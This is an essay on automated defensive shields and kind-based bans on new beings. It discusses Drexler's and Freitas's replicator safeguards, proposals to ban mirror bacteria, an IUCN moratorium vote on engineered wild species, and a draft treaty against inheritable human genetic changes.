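# Defensive Prohibitions on New Kinds of Minds, Bodies and Species

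## What is a defensive shield, and how could it forbid a kind of being?

A defensive prohibition on a kind of being is a rule that treats every member of a class, such as digital minds or humans with heritable genetic changes, as a threat, whatever that member does. People who favour such rules fear that some new beings could multiply or gain power faster than anyone could respond. The wording of the rule matters most when machines enforce it, because an automated defence applies its builders' definition of danger and can't puzzle over an unclear case as a police officer or judge can. A list of forbidden kinds is among the simplest definitions to write.

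The idea of a defensive shield comes from the fear that self-copying machines could escape control. Writers have imagined this since the 1910s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which credits the first discussion of molecular-scale safeguards to *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler called an automated defence an "active shield".

### Drexler's active shield

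Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition, builds the case from what he calls an assembler, a molecular machine that people could program to make almost any structure out of simpler chemicals. An assembler that makes more assemblers is a replicator, and replicators worried him. They could use better materials than the DNA and proteins that living cells depend on, so they might outcompete living things. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell could crowd out real plants, and tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This became known as the gray goo problem. Drexler argued that a replicator catastrophe would take only one speck of ordinary elements, whereas devastating the Earth with bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes.

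Drexler thought accidents were easier to prevent than malice. Engineers could give a replicator a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or make it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory, and they could do the riskiest work in sealed laboratories. Malice is harder to guard against because, as *Engines of Creation* argues, a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system able to thwart it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The danger therefore arrives before the defence. Secrecy and containment can delay it, but Drexler thought that only totalitarian policing of the whole world could hold off independent developers indefinitely, and he judged such policing roughly as dangerous as the replicators themselves. He also thought walls were too brittle, since a single breach could mean disaster. He instead proposed machines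 that would behave somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of all sorts.

In the next chapter, Drexler applied the idea to missiles. The system senses (a thousand missiles have just taken off), assesses (this looks like a first strike) and acts (it tries to destroy them). A system that fires only at massive flights of missiles is useless for attack or blockade, and its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would command it from day to day. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which protects each neighbour from the other and threatens neither. He therefore defined an active shield generally as any automated or partly automated system meant to protect without threatening.

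The missile shield responds to an event, a mass launch, while the white-blood-cell shield has to recognise a thing, preferably before it has done much, because a replicator that doubles quickly leaves little time. Drexler wrote that shields need not sit idle while dangerous weapons accumulate, any more than an immune system waits while bacteria multiply. Acting early is sensible against gray goo, but it matters for bans because it means judging something by what it is or could do, rather than by what it has done.

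Drexler wrote that the shields must help secure "a future with room for diversity". He gave no test for this condition, but other passages suggest what he had in mind. He wrote that people have evolved to love a world rich in living things and ideas, and so have no reason to value gray goo merely because it could spread. In his account, gray goo is a threat because it would destroy nearly everything else. He also wrote that people need to find ways to live with thinking machines and to make them law-abiding citizens. The book's glossary defines "biochauvinism" as the prejudice that biological systems will always have a monopoly on self-reproduction and intelligence. A shield that attacked artificial life or artificial minds on sight would fit badly with these passages.

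Drexler was also sceptical of bans on technologies. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes, so a treaty can define them. But biochemistry leads in small steps to nanotechnology, as computing does to AI, and in his words, "No line defines a natural stopping point." Ordinary inspection also could not find a microscopic replicator or a piece of software. He wanted selective delay while shields were being built. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* proposed a moratorium on artificial replicators. Replacing a ban with a shield does not remove the need to draw a line, however. If biochemistry shades into nanotechnology, the shield's builders will struggle to mark where an ordinary organism ends and a forbidden one begins.

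By 2006 Drexler no longer assumed that anyone would need to build swarms of tiny replicators. In a new opening letter, he wrote that desktop-scale factories would be simpler and more efficient. This weakens the case for fearing an industrial accident more than the case for fearing someone who wants a weapon.

People disagreed from early on about whether shields could work. Drexler argued that they could because defenders would have prepared positions, stockpiles, local knowledge, and automated engineering fast enough to do a million years of design work in one year. He also expected the power that first developed assemblers to stop rivals from catching up, so a shield would face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory. That power would be close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and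 would presumably also define what counts as a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called active shields "a pipe dream" that might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to replicators built for war. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Major Technologies*, replied that effective attack and effective immunity both looked difficult, but both men were giving opinions in an email exchange, which settle little.

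Bostrom (1997), in the message *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, asked whether a shield is a kind of wall or something that permeates the whole domain. This matters for bans because a forbidden being could live outside a wall, but a shield that permeates everything leaves no outside.

### The multipolar version

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, later reworked the shield to avoid a dominant power. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes two dangers. Weapons are getting cheaper, so ever smaller groups can do ever greater harm. But a world government strong enough to stop these groups would be a tempting target for the worst people to take over, and its collapse could be disastrous for everyone. The institute therefore proposes spreading the shield over many independent parts.

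Sensors would record the use of relevant technologies in encrypted form, and artificial monitoring agents would analyse the data without showing it to people. The model is the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about the bag. Cryptography might offer similar privacy. For instance, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it, could show that the monitors had kept to their criteria. The system would release information only when it matched a tripwire, a criterion that the parties had agreed in advance, and a match would trigger robotic enforcement. The system's components would also monitor one another, and if one used force illegitimately, the others would combine to shut it down.

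This whole design depends on its tripwires, and a tripwire needs a definition of danger. The Foresight Institute asks, "How do we define a dangerous activity to monitor for?" Its discussion borrows Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that brings disaster, and adds that people may disagree about the colour of a given ball. It recommends an open network of scientists who pool local knowledge, and simulation of new technologies before anyone can build them. These are ways to search for a definition, but they leave open whether a tripwire should respond to an act, an ability or a kind of being. A coalition that wanted to ban digital minds everywhere could build that ban into the same system without weakening its encryption.

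The word "activity" and the stated aim of stopping hostile acts both point to a rule about acts, but the Institute's account of nuclear monitoring shows how such a rule can become a rule about things. The Institute observes that monitoring for nuclear weapons intrudes little on private life because the average person has no need to trade in uranium. Possession can therefore serve as a proxy for hostile intent, as long as few possessors are innocent. A similar proxy would fail for a class of beings, most of whom might be harmless.

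Could the mutual watching correct a bad definition? It seems unlikely. Redundant parts protect a system when they fail independently. Drexler illustrated this with a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair: with six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, with ten cables over ten million. He added that a dozen spare parts do no good if they share a fatal error in design. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same point to AI monitors that run on one underlying model. They share a blind spot, in the sense that their errors have a correlation r greater than zero. The standard formula for averages shows what follows. If each of N monitors has error variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

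σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N),

which never falls below rσ² however many monitors join. A mistaken tripwire is the extreme case. Every part of the shield has agreed to enforce it, so on that point the correlation is 1 and the extra watchers add nothing. They remain useful against a part that breaks the rules.

The Foresight Institute admits to a great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. It also has no simple answer to the risk that one side deploys a shield first, or strikes to prevent the other from doing so. The design covers only dangers that can be physically observed, and the institute treats AI and attacks on computers separately. The sensors would therefore mostly miss digital minds and self-modifying agents, two of the classes that people most often propose to ban.

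### Kinds, acts and abilities

Suppose a digital mind, an emulation of a human brain, runs on computers it pays for. It has made a dozen copies of itself, with the consent of the machines' owners, and has harmed no one. Whether a shield attacks it depends on the type of rule the shield enforces.

A kind-based rule forbids a being because of what it is. If the rule covers digital minds, it forbids the emulation even though the emulation has done nothing wrong. A conduct-based rule forbids an act, whoever performs it. The emulation hasn't broken into any system or hurt anyone, so this rule allows it unless self-copying is itself an offence. A capability-based rule limits what a being may be able to do. The emulation might exceed the limit because it can copy itself, but the same limit would also apply to a mindless program with that ability. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026)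 presents a proof of concept in which an AI-driven program spreads between computers with no human involved after launch. If that program has no mind, a ban on digital minds wouldn't cover it, even though the ban would cover the harmless emulation.

Drexler's safety devices also show how coarse kinds can be. A replicator that stops after ten copies and cannot survive outside the laboratory is the same kind of thing as one that consumes forests, so a rule can treat them differently only if it is based on their abilities.

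Each type of rule also needs a default for cases that nobody foresaw. A default-allow rule permits anything the rule-makers have not expressly forbidden, while a default-deny rule forbids anything they have not expressly approved. The combinations apply to the emulation as follows.

| | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind-based** | Safe unless the list of banned kinds includes digital minds | A target unless the list of approved kinds includes digital minds |
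| **Conduct-based** | Safe unless copying oneself is a listed offence | Free to do only what someone has approved, so copying needs permission |
| **Capability-based** | Safe unless its copying power exceeds a stated limit | A target until someone certifies its abilities as acceptable |

The default matters most for beings that no one has yet imagined. A kind-based rule with default-deny forbids every kind it does not explicitly permit, so a legislature can ban digital minds without ever having heard of them. The burden of proof then falls on a being that may have no way to argue its case.

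The type of rule also determines what counts as a mistake. Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose a small present-day relative of the shield, a defence inside an AI agent, and use the term "Autoimmunity Rate" for how often it intervenes when it should not. If a conduct-based shield attacked the emulation, the attack would add to that rate. A kind-based shield would count the same attack as a success, because the emulation belongs to the banned kind. Its operators could therefore report an error rate of zero even if it destroyed many harmless beings.

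Still, kind-based rules are appealing. A rule about acts may not apply until the act occurs, which could be too late with a fast replicator. Abilities can be hard to measure, and a clever agent might hide them. A being's material or origin may be easier to check.

### The beings at issue, and what a ban can forbid

Four classes of being come up often. Synthetic organisms are living things whose genes or chemistry people have designed. Altered humans, here, are people with genetic changes that pass to their children. Digital minds are AI systems or emulations of human brains that run on computers. Self-modifying agents can change their own design, abilities or goals. "Synthetic" and "altered" describe a being's history, "digital" describes what it runs on, and "self-modifying" describes something it can do. A ban on self-modifying agents therefore looks partly like a capability-based rule.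 The classes also overlap, since the emulation in the example could learn to edit itself.

The word "ban" covers at least four prohibitions. A ban on creating the emulation applies to its would-be makers and doesn't, by itself, determine what happens to an emulation that already exists. A ban on its existence means deleting it, which may amount to killing if it has experiences. A ban on reproduction lets it run but prohibits copying. A ban on legal standing might let it run and copy itself but deny it the power to own property, make contracts or go to court. A legislature can adopt any one of these without the others. For example, it could punish a doctor for altering an embryo and still give the resulting child every right that other children have. The designers of an automated shield would have to build in this distinction between punishing the maker and acting against the being, because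 a shield that could only destroy what it detects would erase it.

Nobody has built an active shield on this scale, and the Foresight Institute places automated enforcement far in the future, so the best available evidence comes from bans that governments and scientific bodies have adopted or proposed. Their drafters faced much the same task as a shield's designers. They had to define a forbidden kind in words, choose a default, decide which of the four things to prohibit, and deal with borderline cases. Enforcement would differ, however. Prosecutors can decline a case, and officials can refuse an order they think wrong. The Institute considers this friction critical to safety and warns that automatic enforcement lacks it. An over-broad definition that does modest damage in a statute could therefore do much more in a shield. People can also evade real bans or move abroad, but a shield that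 permeated the whole domain would prevent both.

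## When is it right to ban an organism before anyone has made it?

Scientists already want to ban the mirror bacterium, a cell whose molecules would be mirror images of those in every known living thing, before anyone has made one. Most estimates put the ability to do so at least ten years away. The proposed ban is a kind-based rule because it would cover every mirror bacterium, including any engineered to be harmless. Mirror bacteria are probably the best case for such a rule so far.

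### Why a mirror cell might be dangerous

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. The two forms have the same atoms and connections, but neither can be turned to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides, as Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) note in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, the *Science* article that brought the subject to wide attention.

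Molecules in a cell work by fitting together, as a hand fits a glove. Replacing one partner with its mirror image usually spoils the fit, but replacing both restores it. Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror* that a cell with every molecule reversed should therefore, in theory, behave just like the original. Evolution could not produce such a cell, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to flip all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might. Chemists can already make mirror DNA thousands of units long and large, working mirror proteins, while other researchers are learning to assemble ordinary cells from nonliving parts. Someone who mastered both skills could build a mirror cell in the same way as an ordinary one. Adamala and colleagues describe a second route, in which engineers alter a natural bacterium to make mirror molecules and then convert it step by step.

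In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders backed related work. Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, had also worked toward making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because immune systems might fail to detect and clear them. Immune systems detect bacteria largely through receptors that bind to characteristic bacterial molecules. The American Association of Immunologists explains in *AAI Members Among Those Calling for a Stop to Mirror Life Research* that nearly all the molecules human receptors recognise in this way are chiral. Mirror versions might not bind. The body could also struggle to make antibodies, because doing this well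 usually requires cutting a foreign protein into short pieces and displaying them to other immune cells, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in the blood and tissues without the special traits that ordinary pathogens need to invade a particular host, so a single strain might infect people, cattle and wheat.

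Outside the body, bacteria die in large numbers because viruses called phages infect them and other microbes eat or poison them. A phage has to attach to its host and use the host's machinery to copy itself, so natural phages could not infect a mirror cell. Many predators might be unable to digest mirror cells, and most natural antibiotics might not affect them. Mirror bacteria would have one serious handicap, which is that much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. But common bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and engineers could give mirror bacteria the ability to eat ordinary glucose.

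Adamala and her 37 co-authors concluded from this that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and most had started out sceptical. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. Two of the scientists, Jack Szostak and John Glass, later summarised it at a US National Academies workshop, where they said a first mirror bacterium was plausibly 10 to 30 years away.

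### Why the authors rejected containment

Adamala and colleagues considered and rejected the usual approach to a dangerous microbe, which is to handle it carefully. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, took that approach and led to the biosafety levels that laboratories still use, which require stronger containment for riskier work.

A mirror bacterium could be made to depend on a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature, the same idea as Drexler's synthetic vitamin for replicators. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" argues that the bacterium could evolve to survive without the nutrient, or someone could make a mistake. Several such dependencies would lower the chance of escape but not eliminate it. More importantly, the paper warns of deliberate misuse. Once a mirror bacterium with such safeguards exists, removing them would be comparatively straightforward, and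 others could copy the method of building it. This weakens the usual complaint that a ban on a whole kind of organism treats its safe and dangerous members alike, since a competent biologist could turn a safe one into a dangerous one.

Mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and even mirror phages are conceivable, but nobody could deploy them across the whole living world fast enough to keep up with mirror bacteria as they spread and evolved.

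"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" therefore recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and said funders should refuse to pay for it. It also recommended blocking two ingredients, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and considering whether to monitor purchases of mirror DNA components. Chemists could still make mirror proteins and RNA for drugs and experiments, and most work on synthetic cells could continue. Some mirror molecules make promising medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium might manufacture these molecules cheaply, but chemists can make them without one, so the authors thought little would be lost by a ban.

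Unlike most kind-based rules, theirs defines the kind by the property that produces the danger. Reversed chirality would keep the immune system from detecting these organisms and phages from infecting them. A rule against "synthetic organisms" would select organisms by how they were made, which tells little about what they can do.

### From a warning to a funding ban

In February 2025, scientists and others met in California for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. They produced 27 entreaties, each needing endorsement from at least a tenth of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One said that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Although the threshold for endorsement was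 low, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had signed this entreaty by April, Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports.

This wording places the burden of proof on the would-be maker. Most research rules allow an experiment unless a regulator shows that it is dangerous enough to stop. The entreaty is a small default-deny exception, forbidding the experiment until someone shows that it is safe. It is also a little stricter than the *Science* article, whose condition was compelling evidence that mirror life would not pose "extraordinary dangers". A finding that mirror bacteria were no worse than cholera might meet that condition, but it would hardly meet the entreaty's.

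Both are moratoria that end when a condition is met rather than on a set date, and the condition may be hard to meet. Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026), in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*, describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because policymakers want better evidence before they regulate, but some of the research needed to get it would also bring mirror life closer. Many of the apparent gaps in knowledge are also the technical obstacles that now prevent anyone from building a mirror cell. Researchers can safely test whether immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but they would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to test one. Such a moratorium could therefore last indefinitely even if the fear behind it were mistaken.

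Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and warned that a catastrophe was plausible. The WHO described its guidance framework as a tool for states and did not call for a ban. In March, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The board asked for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone could cross them.

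The most concrete step came on 20 July 2026, when the US government issued its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal money for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. It mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, which includes creating them under the first of these, "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent". An institution that breaks the policy can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for further life sciences funding for up to five years.

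The footnote is odd because it names a kind of organism, mirror life, in a policy that its drafters describe as a move from lists of agents to an assessment of risk. They may have had a good reason. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported complaints that the policy's general language is too vague for researchers to tell in advance what it forbids. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too loose or too restrictive. About half of the 40 projects that the government had suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A ban on making mirror organisms is easier to follow than the general language, although the policy doesn't define the term.

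The footnote governs only federal funding, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. Scientists may still design dangerous organisms on a computer unless the work involves a foreign entity on the government's list of concerns. Huxiu reported that, as of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

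### How strong is the evidence of danger?

Some scientists doubt that anyone will be able to build a mirror organism soon, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (*MIT Technology Review*, April 2026), which reported that the work would be tremendously complicated and expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues guess that a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the wait, and they know of nobody who is trying. A long delay makes a ban less urgent, but it is hardly a reason to oppose one, since forbidding something that nobody can yet do places little burden on anyone.

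A speaker at the National Academies workshop questioned the danger itself, observing that the proposed hazards of mirror life rest mostly on the suppositions that it would have few predators in the wild and that immune systems would fail to recognise it. The speaker added that fairly few scientists had raised the alarm, without wide involvement from their field.

Neither supposition is certain. The technical report allows that some defences depend less on handedness. One is the alternative complement pathway, a set of blood proteins that can attack microbes without first recognising a specific molecule. Some antimicrobial peptides might also work, and nobody knows whether the white blood cells that swallow bacteria could swallow and kill mirror ones. Ireland adds that glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems tell self from non-self, already vary in handedness between species. An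 immune system may therefore have more experience of reversed sugars than the simple picture suggests. David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, told the immunologists' association that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, though he found the technical report more reasoned. He thought the article neglected the immune system's capacity to respond, the complexity of what makes a bacterium virulent, and the large stock of drugs that might help.

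The early evidence on drugs goes against Perrin. Simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, though simulations are weaker evidence than laboratory tests. Most of the danger to people depends on the claim that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the same centre has said that this claim shouldn't be hard to check for someone with a laboratory and funding.

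A ban on mirror bacteria can be justified even if the dissenters are largely right that the risk is "probably overstated". Let p be the chance that creating the bacteria leads to disaster, H the harm of that disaster, and B the benefit of having the bacteria beyond what people can get by other means. Creation is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × H. If the harm would be a million times the benefit, the chance of disaster must be below one in a million, and an overstated risk could still be much higher than that. This may be why people who disagree about the risk mostly agree about the ban. According to an account that speakers later quoted at the National Academies, no one at the 2025 Asilomar meeting argued that the benefits of mirror life outweighed the risks.

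This calculation is dangerous if people use it on its own. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe that a new being might cause, assign it a tiny probability, multiply by the value of the biosphere, and so justify banning nearly anything. The mirror-life argument avoids this problem because it specifies a mechanism whose parts other scientists can check separately. If immune cells turned out to kill anything coated in mirror proteins, p would fall for a reason that everyone could inspect.

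### Where does the line fall?

Research could progress from mirror molecules to mirror cells, and the hard question is how far it should be allowed to go, in particular whether anyone should make a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine in a test tube, without a living cell, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. The WHO notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Fady told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make one, although he could accept the use of mirror ribosomes outside cells if nobody ever put one into an organism.

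The definition of mirror life also needs care. The WHO describes it as lifeforms composed entirely of mirror-image biomolecules. Read literally, this leaves out a hybrid cell that still has a few natural parts, and the stepwise route to a mirror bacterium would pass through such hybrids. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in *Science*, partly avoids this problem by calling for a ban on research that has the goal of creating a mirror bacterium. But a rule about goals does little to stop a chemist who wants only to make better drugs from publishing the last piece needed to build one.

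A group led by the social ethicist John Evans tried to deal with this. Presenting their work at the National Academies, its members agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria but wanted to keep the rules from limiting useful research. They proposed points at which researchers would stop and deliberate. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, replied that this procedure works well for legitimate scientists but overlooks people who would build and release mirror organisms to cause harm. That objection seems right for the last few steps. Deliberation can't undo the publication of a method, so some limits have to come early enough that a malicious group would still face years of expensive work. The *Science* paper had recommended much the same thing.

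Uncertainty about where the line falls is itself a burden, and clear rules can be less of a burden than researchers expect. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop where participants repeatedly discussed Cambridge, Massachusetts, which passed strict ordinances on gene splicing in the 1970s. Industry challenged them and lost in the state's highest court. The biotechnology company Biogen then chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules there were settled.

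### Freitas and the foraging replicators

A quarter of a century earlier, Freitas had proposed a similar moratorium for machines. His worry was the gray goo problem, and he was the first to put systematic numbers on it. If replicators grow without limit, their mass after time t is

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a replicator takes to build a copy. Freitas estimated that the simplest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds per copy. Living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. A single replicator would reach that mass in about 76 multiples of τ, or roughly two hours.

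Self-replicating machines that consumed the biosphere quickly would be noticed, because replicators give off heat as they work. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which leaves time to respond. He also thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would take a long and deliberate effort to design.

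Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments in nonbiological hardware, and for this purpose defined artificial life as "autonomous foraging replicators". Each word of that definition narrows the ban. A factory robot that can't copy itself isn't a replicator, and a replicator that needs prepared feedstock doesn't forage. Freitas also pointed to designs in which the machines get their instructions from a central broadcast and stop when it stops, so they aren't autonomous. The part of the rule that has aged worst is "nonbiological hardware", which depends on what the replicator is made of rather than what it can do. Freitas exempted software simulations, as essential preparation for defence, and purely biological organisms, because researchers already followed the guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health. A mirror bacterium would presumably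 fall under the second exemption, although it forages, replicates and needs no outside instructions.

The definition could also be too wide. It has no limit on size, place or intelligence, so it would cover a colony of robots that mined an asteroid and built more robots, even if the colony posed no threat to the Earth and some of its members had minds. Freitas was thinking of microscopic machines that eat forests. His recommendation also gives no date or condition for lifting the moratorium.

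Freitas wanted active defenses as well as a ban. A patient attacker could let replicators multiply quietly and then order them all to destroy living things at the same time, so he thought defenders should strike before the order came. If a replicator takes a time τ to copy itself and a defensive machine takes a time d to disable one replicator, defenders can hold the population steady with a total mass d/τ times that of the replicators. If d is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, a tenth of the mass is enough. But defenders first have to find the replicators, so he proposed infrared satellites to look for hot spots and, in the longer term, machines that would inspect the living world cell by cell.

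Freitas put the number of cells in plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells at about 3 × 10²⁶. Inspecting each cell once a year means inspecting about 10¹⁹ every second. If each inspection takes 100 seconds, this requires about 10²¹ nanorobots. Their total volume would be only about 1,000 cubic metres, and at ten trillionths of a watt each they would use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1 per cent of the power that humanity generated at the time. Freitas estimated that they would first detect a milligram of replicators hidden in a large redwood within about a tenth of a second.

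Energy is therefore not the obstacle, but the monitors would also have to tell an intruder from everything that belongs in a cell. Freitas listed protocols for doing this among the things that still needed research. At his figure of 3 × 10²⁶ inspections a year, an error rate of one in 10²⁰ would still produce three million false alarms annually. His estimate also leaves out bacteria, which he took to be about half of all living mass, so a mirror bacterium in the soil could go uninspected. For a threat of that sort, stopping anyone from making the first one looks far more practical than searching for its descendants.

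### A moratorium that failed by one vote

Engineered wild species are a useful comparison because the arguments for a ban sound similar. People have altered an organism, it may spread, and nobody may be able to recall it. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, including governments, nongovernmental groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, met in Abu Dhabi and voted on Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. It lost by one vote, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) reports that Motion 87, a policy on synthetic biology in conservation, passed with 88 per cent in favour.

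Members could back both the policy and the moratorium without contradiction, since the policy doesn't approve any particular release. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the policy in *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) but said it was "not a blanket endorsement". Supporters of the moratorium had also tried softer language, offering "precautionary deferment" as an alternative title in a later draft of IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*. That draft also cited a 2004 resolution on a moratorium on further releases of any genetically modified organism.

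This proposal split conservationists, while the mirror-life ban found few open opponents. Part of the reason is that the proposal would have given up something many members badly wanted, whereas almost nobody wants a mirror bacterium for its own sake. The Outreach Network argues that more than a million species face extinction and that genetic engineering might help on the scale required. Critics, as GMWatch reports, saw the outcome as a betrayal of conservation's first principles.

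The class of "genetically engineered wild species" is also far more mixed. It could include a tree altered to resist a fungus and a mosquito altered to wipe out its own population. The tree might spread slowly and harm nothing, while the mosquito would be designed to change an ecosystem. No single mechanism makes both dangerous, so evidence about one is little help in judging the other. Engineered organisms also already live outdoors. Jonathan Silberg, a bioscientist at Rice University, noted after the 2025 Asilomar meeting that farmers use nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres in the United States. One of the entreaties from that meeting proposed assessing releases by their measurable hazards and by how well people could reduce them, which suits such a varied class better than a single verdict.

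Irreversibility alone did not settle the vote, and it probably shouldn't have. Extinction is irreversible too, so refusing to release an engineered organism can also lead to a permanent loss. With mirror life, almost all the risk of irreversible harm comes from allowing it. A government that bans it can lift the ban next year and will have lost some time, but nobody could remove mirror bacteria from the soil once they were released.

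The mirror-life ban is also easier to justify because bacteria, as far as anyone knows, have no experiences. Deciding not to make them harms no being that might have enjoyed its life, and destroying a mirror culture would wrong nobody. The ban restricts researchers, who can argue their case in journals and at conferences and can turn to other work. Even if all the biology were settled, a ban on a kind of being that could think or suffer would need a further argument, because a member of that kind might have a claim to exist, a question that doesn't arise when assessing the risks of bacteria.

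## Why have lawyers proposed to outlaw inheritable changes to humans?

In 2002, three lawyers in the United States drafted the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, *Protecting the Endangered Human*, 2002). The treaty aimed to prevent the birth of people with deliberate genetic changes that their children would inherit. Such people could certainly think and suffer. The lawyers feared that these changes would eventually produce a new species, and that it and ordinary humans might try to exterminate each other.

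Article 1 would require governments to stop anyone from starting, or trying to start, a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm intentionally altered in an inheritable way. Article 2 would apply the same rule to cloning, in which a scientist typically puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. Governments would have to pass criminal laws and supervise fertility clinics, and no country could join while exempting itself from part of the text. The lawyers also wanted a monitoring body to denounce violators, and they wanted to make starting either kind of pregnancy an international crime.

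The treaty would make an act criminal because of the kind of child it would produce. Article 1 would cover an embryo in which doctors had replaced a faulty gene with the ordinary version, as well as one designed for superhuman strength. The treaty is also a default-deny rule. Annas and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which the person proposing a risky activity must show that it will probably do more good than harm. They argued that the only way to place this burden on supporters of the activity is to outlaw it, so that they have to change the law first.

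The treaty adopts only one of the four prohibitions that a ban can contain, the prohibition on creation. None of its six articles deals with a child born in breach of the treaty.

### The argument for the treaty

Annas and colleagues thought that safety alone justified the treaty. Genes interact in complex ways, so the first attempts to alter or clone people would be dangerous experiments on children, and many scientists doubted that the results would ever be predictable. The lawyers also thought that cloning would restrict a child's future and encourage a new eugenics. But a treaty to preserve the species also needs an argument about the species, and theirs, which they said had received the least attention, is roughly as follows.

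1. If cloning works, people will go on to alter genes in order to have "better" children.
2. If that works too, a new species or subspecies will emerge, the posthuman.
3. Human rights depend on membership in a single human species, so a split would undermine them.
4. Posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might expect this and kill the posthumans first.
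5. Only a body that represents everyone on the planet may accept a danger to everyone, so no scientist, company or nation may go ahead alone.
6. Scientists can move abroad, so national bans are not enough.

Some lawyers concluded that the world needed a treaty against cloning and inheritable changes to humans. They described both as crimes against humanity "of a unique sort", because the techniques could alter the essence of humanity and so the foundation of human rights.

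This is a strange use of the term, because the article's examples, slavery and genocide, are attacks on people. A doctor could commit the new crime at the request of loving parents and produce a healthy child who was glad to be alive, so the victim would have to be human nature rather than any particular person. Annas and colleagues acknowledged that international law did not yet recognise such a crime, and they thought it more urgent to create new offences than to widen the definition that the International Criminal Court uses.

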